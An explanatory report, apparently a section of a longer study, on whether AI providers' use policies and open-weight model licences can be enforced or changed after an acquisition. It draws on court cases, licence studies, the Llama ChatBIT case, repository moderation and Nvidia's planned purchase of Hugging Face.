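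In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a U.S. federal appeals court held that a new owner's contract terms did not bind a customer who had not been told about them. The man had signed up for long-distance calls with America Online, which then sold that business to Talk America. Talk America posted a new contract on its website, with extra charges and a clause that sent disputes to arbitration, but did not tell him, and he went on using the service for four years. The court reasoned that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. Halden should therefore write to every customer of Fennick Chat before it relies on a new use policy. In the EU, a term that lets a company change a consumer contract without a valid reason stated in the contract may be unfair and so unenforceable.

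Customers with enough influence can get the rules fixed by contract. OpenAI's government contract holds the customer to the policies in force when the contract took effect, so later versions should not apply automatically. For other customers, whether the rules can change depends on the kind of promise. The table assumes that Fennick had adopted terms like those of OpenAI and Anthropic before Halden bought it.

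| What the customer wants | Can it hold Halden to this? |
|---|---|
| Service until the end of the contract | Mostly. ConductAtlas quotes OpenAI's promise to deliver its services for the whole term, but a provider can still suspend a customer for breaking the rules |
| The same model throughout | Usually not, since the provider can update the service |
| The same price | Only for a while. Anthropic's new rates can take effect 30 days after it posts them, according to ConductAtlas |
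| No training on its data | Yes, while the term stands. Anthropic's commercial terms contain this promise |
| A use policy that still permits its product | Only if the contract fixes the policy's date |
| Strict enforcement against other people | No |

The last row matters most for safety. A use policy binds customers but seldom obliges the provider to enforce it. If Halden cut Fennick's abuse team from twelve people to two, neither the pharmacy chain nor a person harassed by another customer using Fennick Chat could sue over the cut under the contract. The victim would have to rely on product liability, negligence or a regulator. The chain might have a claim for deception if Halden kept advertising Fennick's old standards.

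A stricter policy can hurt customers too. Suppose Fennick allowed apps that offer counselling, and Halden, worried about lawsuits, bans them. A small company that runs such an app may lose its whole business over a rule that did not exist when it signed up. Halden is entitled to decide that the use is too risky, but it could give the company several months to move, as providers do when they retire a model.

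### Grok's use policy before and after the merger

There is little sign that xAI's rules on sexualised images, the most controversial subject, changed after SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. When Grok's image scandal began, xAI's policy already barred users from depicting real people in a pornographic way and from sexualising children. After the merger, xAI still relied on its terms against such images, as it did when it sued a user in July. In August, OpenAI said that xAI's terms were similar to its own, which suggests that the rules on distillation also stayed the same, although OpenAI was an opponent with reason to make xAI look hypocritical. This evidence does not cover the rest of the policy.

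The rule against sexual images did not stop Grok from producing them, and the states' lawsuits are mostly about its safeguards and marketing. Comparing only the policy's wording before and after February would therefore reveal almost nothing about that dispute. More useful evidence would be monthly figures, from before and after the sale, on how many accounts the company closed for making such images, how quickly it closed them, and how many requests its filters refused.

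## Enforcing use policies on downloadable models

A provider can close the account of someone who misuses a hosted model. Nobody needs an account to run a copy of Fennick Open on their own computer, so its use policy is only a set of terms in the licence that came with the weights. To enforce them, whoever owns the rights has to discover the misuse, identify the user, and persuade that person, a repository or a court to act.

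### How a licence controls use in theory

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets people use, copy, change and distribute the model worldwide for free, but requires them to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, a separate web page that the agreement includes by reference. People accept these terms by clicking a button, or by using or distributing any part of the model.

The agreement also has a flow-down clause, which requires each recipient to pass the same use restrictions on to the next. Anyone who distributes the model, an adapted version of it, or a product that contains it must include a copy of the agreement. If a user breaks any term, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. If the user refuses, Meta can sue in California courts.

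Suppose Fennick Open has a licence like this that forbids using the model to give medical advice, as several well-known model licences do. A hobbyist retrains the model on nursing textbooks and uploads the result as NurseHelper. The clinic in the dosing case then builds its assistant on NurseHelper. If the hobbyist attached Fennick's terms, then the clinic accepted them, and its assistant has broken them since its first day. Halden, which now owns Fennick's rights, can tell the clinic to delete the model and can go to court if it refuses.

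Halden would probably hear about the clinic only after the child had gone to hospital. By then the breach would be most useful to Halden as a defence, because it could argue that the clinic had no permission to use the model this way. That defence might fail if a court thought any developer would have foreseen the misuse.

### Licences with and without forbidden uses

The best-known licences written to restrict how a model is used are the Open Responsible AI Licences (OpenRAIL). According to the preamble of the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, which covers some image models, the restrictions exist so that the licensor can enforce the licence if somebody misuses the model. People can release adapted versions on other terms, but those terms must include at least the same use restrictions. BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License*, for models that write code, similarly requires companies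 that let others use the model over the internet to include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in their agreements with users.

That phrase leaves open who can enforce the terms. The hobbyist's agreement with the clinic may be valid between the two of them, but Halden isn't a party to it and would have to show that it gave Halden a right to sue. The blog post *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) questioned whether the drafters had meant to act against unethical uses or mostly to express concern about them, since the terms could have done much more.

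Meta's licence also has commercial conditions. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission, and anyone who builds on the model and distributes the result must display "Built with Llama".

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT forbid no uses. This is partly a matter of definition, since the Open Source Initiative defines open source in a way that rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out. A licence that bans a use such as military work therefore cannot meet the definition.

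| Licence | Forbidden uses | What people must pass on | When the owner can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL family | A list in the licence | At least the same list | The copyright permission is irrevocable, but covers only people who keep to the conditions |
| Llama 4 | Meta's acceptable-use policy | A copy of the whole agreement | After a breach |
| Apache 2.0, MIT | None | The licence text and copyright notices | Not because of how somebody uses the model |

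*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined 500 leading models and found that 307 had permissive licences, including 223 that used Apache 2.0. Most popular open-weight models therefore come with no use policy that a new owner could enforce.

### Llama and the Chinese military researchers

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an early version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military purposes. Some of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. Meta's policy forbids military use. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy" (Daily Maverick, 2024). Reuters noted that Meta had limited ways to enforce the policy because its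 models are public.

Reuters learned about ChatBIT because the researchers had published papers on it. Meta could have ended their licence and told them to delete the model, but it could not have checked whether they did. A judgment from a Californian court would have had little effect on a military institute in China.

In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), Meta also called the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of its model irrelevant when China was investing more than $1 trillion in technology and Chinese companies were releasing open models of their own. Fortune added that nobody knew whether ChatBIT was in use. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the case showed the need for export controls. Meta was probably right that one old model made little difference to China's army, but that is no reason to think the policy could have prevented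 a more serious case.

Days later, Meta offered Llama to American government agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin, for national-security work, as TechRadar reported. The policy still banned military uses for everybody else, since an owner is free to give some users more permission than others. The ban had probably kept large American contractors, whose lawyers read licences, from building on Llama until Meta gave them permission. It had not stopped the Chinese researchers, who used the model without permission.

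Meta cannot see how people use its downloaded models, so it relies on others to report violations. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives an email address for doing so. A buyer that took over a model family and did not maintain such an address would lose one of its few ways of learning about misuse.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

The conditions in a free licence are much stronger when copyright supports them, because a copyright owner can act against anyone who copies the work without permission, including people who never agreed to a contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied files from a hobbyist's free software for model railways without the notices that its licence required. A US federal appeals court held that breaking such conditions could be copyright infringement.

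Copyright may not cover model weights. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that courts could regard weights as purely functional, which would leave them unprotected. American copyright law also requires a human author, and a training algorithm sets the weights. Developers could reply that people chose the data, design and training settings, and that these choices were creative enough to qualify for copyright. No settled precedent existed by August 2026, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

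Without copyright, the owner has to rely on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the terms. The hobbyist who downloaded Fennick Open from its official page agreed to them. If the hobbyist then uploaded NurseHelper with an MIT label and no mention of Fennick's terms, the clinic agreed to nothing that Halden could enforce. But if Halden held copyright in the model, the hobbyist could not give away permissions that Fennick had withheld. The clinic would be infringing without knowing it, and Halden could demand that it stop.

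A contract claim against the hobbyist has problems too. Henderson and Lemley note that courts in some parts of the United States refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy. Even if a court enforced the contract, damages normally compensate the owner's loss, and Fennick gave the model away, so there may be little loss to compensate. Halden might persuade a judge to order the hobbyist to stop, but other people would already have copies.

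Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that model creators had suspended some accounts but that none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids harassment, and many people had used the model to make sexual images of others without consent, so there were many possible test cases. Since then, xAI has sued a user of Grok over sexual images, but Grok is a hosted service, so the case will not settle whether a licence on downloaded weights is enforceable.

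Public authorities have had less trouble finding a legal basis for enforcement. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The city did not need to own the models or prove that anyone had accepted a licence. This supports Henderson and Lemley's view that statutes should decide which uses of AI are illegal. They worry that private terms discourage honest research and let companies restrain competitors, though they accept that relying on statutes would give developers fewer ways to prevent misuse.

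A statute can also require a provider to enforce its licence. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of AI image, video and audio generators to put a hidden label in what their systems make. If they license such a system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the labelling function. A provider that learns a licensee has removed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The law makes clear that the provider may withdraw permission, but the provider must still find the licensee, and revoking the licence does not remove the file from the licensee's computer.

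If Halden buys "all rights" in Fennick Open through an asset sale, those rights may not include a copyright, because the model may not have one. The sale agreement should therefore also transfer Fennick's licence agreements with the people who downloaded the model, along with any claims over past breaches. Otherwise, only Fennick may be able to sue, and it may have closed. In a merger, these agreements and claims pass automatically.

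### Restrictions that disappear in copies

Use restrictions often disappear when somebody adapts a model or builds it into a product. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared about 320,000 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. The licence differed in 15% of the pairs, mostly moving away from the terms of Llama, OpenRAIL and Google's Gemma models towards permissive licences. Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on an adapted model to include the agreement, which bans some sexual content, among other uses. When a Gemma descendant's licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such rules.

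Many of the original models had permissive licences, which generally allow people to release adapted versions under different terms, so the 15% figure is not a rate of breaches. The study also relies on what uploaders declared, so it misses people who never said which model they started from. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal action, which fits the lack of lawsuits.

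Licence terms appear to be lost far more often once developers put models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of about 362,000 links between a model and a project, 35.5% had conflicting licences. In most of these conflicts, a project with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific licence such as Llama's. Only 0.4% of the projects that used models with AI-specific licences kept the terms of those licences.

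These results probably overstate how often developers break the law. Many projects contain only a model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when they run, so their developers may never distribute the model. A program's own code can also have a different licence from the model it uses, as long as the model's terms come with it. The results also depend heavily on the rules applied. When Jewitt and colleagues checked the same links against two compatibility tables designed for ordinary software, they found conflicts in only 3.2% and 1.1%. The 0.4% figure is better evidence that people who use software built on these models seldom see the models' use restrictions.

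Even the light duties in permissive licences often go unmet. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Where a model did come with complete notices, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept them. Yet 74.2% of the GitHub applications had complete licence documents of their own, so software developers know how to include them. If they rarely copy a short notice, they seem unlikely to pass on a list of forbidden uses.

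Safety information also becomes sparser as models are fine-tuned. In Laufer and colleagues' study, the written descriptions of fine-tuned models were about half as long as those of the models they came from, and around 30% contained a phrase showing that software had generated them. A warning that Halden posts about Fennick Open's doses would be unlikely to appear on the page of a model two generations later.

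### What a new owner can change

The owner of a model family can choose new terms for each release. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a user's own machine, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Older Llama models kept their terms. That month, Meta's website still carried the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which has the same flow-down and termination clauses as the Llama 4 version.

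An owner can also loosen the terms on models it has already released, but tightening them is much harder. Halden can stop offering Fennick Open under the old licence and publish the same weights under a stricter one, but people who already have the model can keep using it on the terms they accepted. Apache 2.0 and the OpenRAIL licences describe their copyright permission as irrevocable, and Meta can end a Llama licence only if the user breaks it. The MIT licence doesn't specify whether its permission can be withdrawn, and lawyers disagree about whether an owner could withdraw permission it gave for free. A court would probably protect a company that had built a product relying on that permission.

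A new owner might instead try editing the policy. Meta's use policy is on a web page, so whoever controls the page could add forbidden uses. *Douglas*, the case about the telephone customer who never heard of his new contract, suggests that such a change would not bind people who weren't told about it. Meta avoids some of the confusion by keeping a separate policy page for each version of Llama.

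Licence terms can also matter when a company that uses a model is sold. Meta's licence is non-transferable, so a company that buys the assets of a start-up built on Llama 4 cannot simply take over the start-up's licence. Most buyers can download the model and accept the same terms themselves, but a buyer that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out would need Meta's permission, which Meta can refuse. If that buyer instead bought the whole start-up and kept it as a subsidiary, the start-up could argue that it was within the limit because the two were separate companies on the release date.

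### The move to permissive licences in 2026

Several developers have recently stopped trying to restrict uses through licences. The Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW in 2025 as a permissive licence for everything that comes with a model, including the weights, code, documentation and data, whereas existing licences dealt mainly with source code. In May 2026 the foundation released version 1.1, and Nvidia announced that it would adopt the licence for future releases in four model families, including Nemotron.

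By the end of August, 12 groups of publishers had used OpenMDW for 48 sets of models, according to *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the licence's own website. Most of these, 30 of the 48, were Nvidia's. Poolside chose OpenMDW for its Laguna 2.1 models, so whoever ends up looking after them has no use policy to enforce. According to the post, earlier models in Nvidia's four families do not switch to OpenMDW automatically, so two models with the same family name may have different rules.

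Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July under its own licence, as reported in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially, and some large users must display the model's name. These conditions protect Moonshot's business, and they are easier to enforce than a ban on harmful uses because a company selling Kimi K3 has to advertise it.

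Critics of the permissive trend can point out that even a weak ban gives honest companies a rule to follow and repositories a reason to act. Supporters can reply that a list of forbidden uses creates legal doubt for hospitals and researchers but does little to stop people who mean harm. The ChatBIT case supports the second view more than the first. Still, a steward that chooses OpenMDW for a capable model gives up the benefits of a ban and should expect repositories to do more to prevent misuse.

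### Repositories as the remaining point of control

Most people get open-weight models from a handful of sites. Unlike the developer, these sites can set rules about content, control who downloads a model, and take it down.

Hugging Face has sometimes enforced other people's licences. In 2022 and 2023 it removed models that imitated Xi Jinping, China's leader, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). One produced singing in Xi's voice. Hugging Face's staff said publicly that the uploader was using the model for political purposes, which a clause in the licence of an underlying project did not allow. Nobody had to decide whether copyright covered the weights, because a site can remove whatever its own terms allow. The decision also shows the risk of this kind of enforcement, since a private company took down political satire, or something close to it, under a clause that few people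 would have read.

A publisher can also gate a model. On Hugging Face, people must then log in, share their contact details and accept the publisher's conditions before they download it, and the publisher can choose to approve each request manually. A gate gives Halden proof of who agreed to the licence and a list of people to warn about the dosing fault, so Fennick should hand the list over with the model if privacy law allows. However, a single approved user can upload an ungated copy elsewhere.

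Taking a model down from one site does not remove the copies that users have already downloaded. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models made to recreate real people. Users had made sexual images with such models without the subjects' consent. 404 Media reported that payment processors had pressured the site, which suggests that card companies had brought about a ban that the models' licences had not. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users had already begun organising on the chat service Discord, and through this effort they re-uploaded about 5,000 models to Hugging Face.

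Advance notice usually helps users of a retired model, but here it gave people time to save the files Civitai wanted to remove. Before announcing the ban, Civitai could have sent the files' digital fingerprints to other repositories so they could check uploads for copies, though anyone could defeat that check by changing a single weight. Hugging Face could also have searched for the names of well-known people, since users would have a hard time finding a model that imitates a celebrity unless its uploader named the person.

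Repositories could also do more about licences that are lost when models are adapted. When an uploader states which model an adapted version came from, Hugging Face could compare the two licences and ask for an explanation if, for example, a model adapted from Gemma is labelled MIT. Jewitt and colleagues' prototype tool found an acceptable alternative licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and software projects, so many of these are errors that a prompt might fix. A prompt would not help when uploaders hide where a model came from.

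The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, including model repositories, to let people report illegal content and to give uploaders reasons for removing their content. These duties still apply if the site changes owners. They do not clearly cover a model that is legal but breaks its licence. Enforcement against such models depends largely on the site's own rules, which a new owner can rewrite.

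### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. The deal would let Nvidia decide which models stay on the site, though it would not change who owns them.

Huang promised that Hugging Face will keep its brand, remain an open platform and support open models from every developer. He also promised that its users will be free to choose their own software, cloud company and hardware, and will not have to use Nvidia's chips. These promises address the commercial fear that Nvidia would use the site to favour its own products.

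The announcement has almost nothing about moderation. Huang wrote that Nvidia could help improve the site's "safety" and its evaluation of models, but did not explain how. He did not mention content rules, gated access, takedowns or appeals, or whether the site will reserve the names of deleted accounts to stop strangers from taking them over. These omissions are weak evidence of Nvidia's plans, because companies seldom discuss moderation when announcing a purchase. Hugging Face's existing rules stay in place until somebody changes them.

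Moderation could improve or worsen under Nvidia. Checking millions of models is expensive, and Nvidia can afford far more reviewers and computing than Hugging Face could. But Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run these models, so it gains when more models circulate. It is also the site's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models there, so after the deal it would judge complaints about its own models as well as its rivals'. If Hugging Face removed a rival's model for safety reasons, the rival could suspect a commercial motive, and staff might hesitate to make justified removals for fear of that accusation.

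Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face should close in 2027 and faces a US antitrust inquiry. Until it closes, American merger law bars Nvidia from taking control, so Hugging Face's present management still makes moderation decisions. The inquiry is about competition and may not address moderation, just as the British review of Microsoft and Inflection did not address the care of Pi's users. It could still affect moderation indirectly if the authorities required Nvidia to treat all model makers equally. Unless that condition allowed for removing dangerous models, an uploader could use it to fight a takedown.

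Huang's promises concern openness, and he made them in a blog post that Nvidia can revise. Nvidia could add promises about moderation before the deal closes. The two most useful would be to publish how many models the site removes and why, with separate figures for Nvidia's own models, and to let someone outside the company decide appeals against removals. Neither would require Nvidia to host fewer models, and both would make it easier to tell whether the change of owner had made the site more or less careful.

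### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to make a model less useful for harm before anyone downloads it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises used in later training, but kept general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It planned to publish the weights by November 4.

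Moonshot tested the result on its own benchmark, which measures how well a model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the safety measures.

The filtering therefore worked, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor at hacking, so publishing its weights would give the public a better hacking tool. This is probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may work better for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen, because a developer can remove that knowledge without weakening the model much in other areas.

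Someone could also put the missing material back by fine-tuning the model on it. They would have to collect suitable data and pay for the training, which is more work than switching off a filter but far less than building a model from scratch. Leaving the material out also makes the model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure older software that gets little attention, which is harder with a model that is worse at finding vulnerabilities.

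Despite these limits, filtering has an advantage over a licence because it applies to every copy. It still works after an uploader deletes the terms, a repository changes hands or the original developer closes. It has no effect on weights that are already public, so Halden could use it only for the next Fennick Open. Halden would also need Fennick's training records to know what the old model was trained on.

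Filtering training data can reduce misuse, but it can also make honest mistakes worse. If Halden removed medical texts to keep people from using the model as a doctor, some clinics would use it anyway, and the doses it recommended would probably be less accurate.
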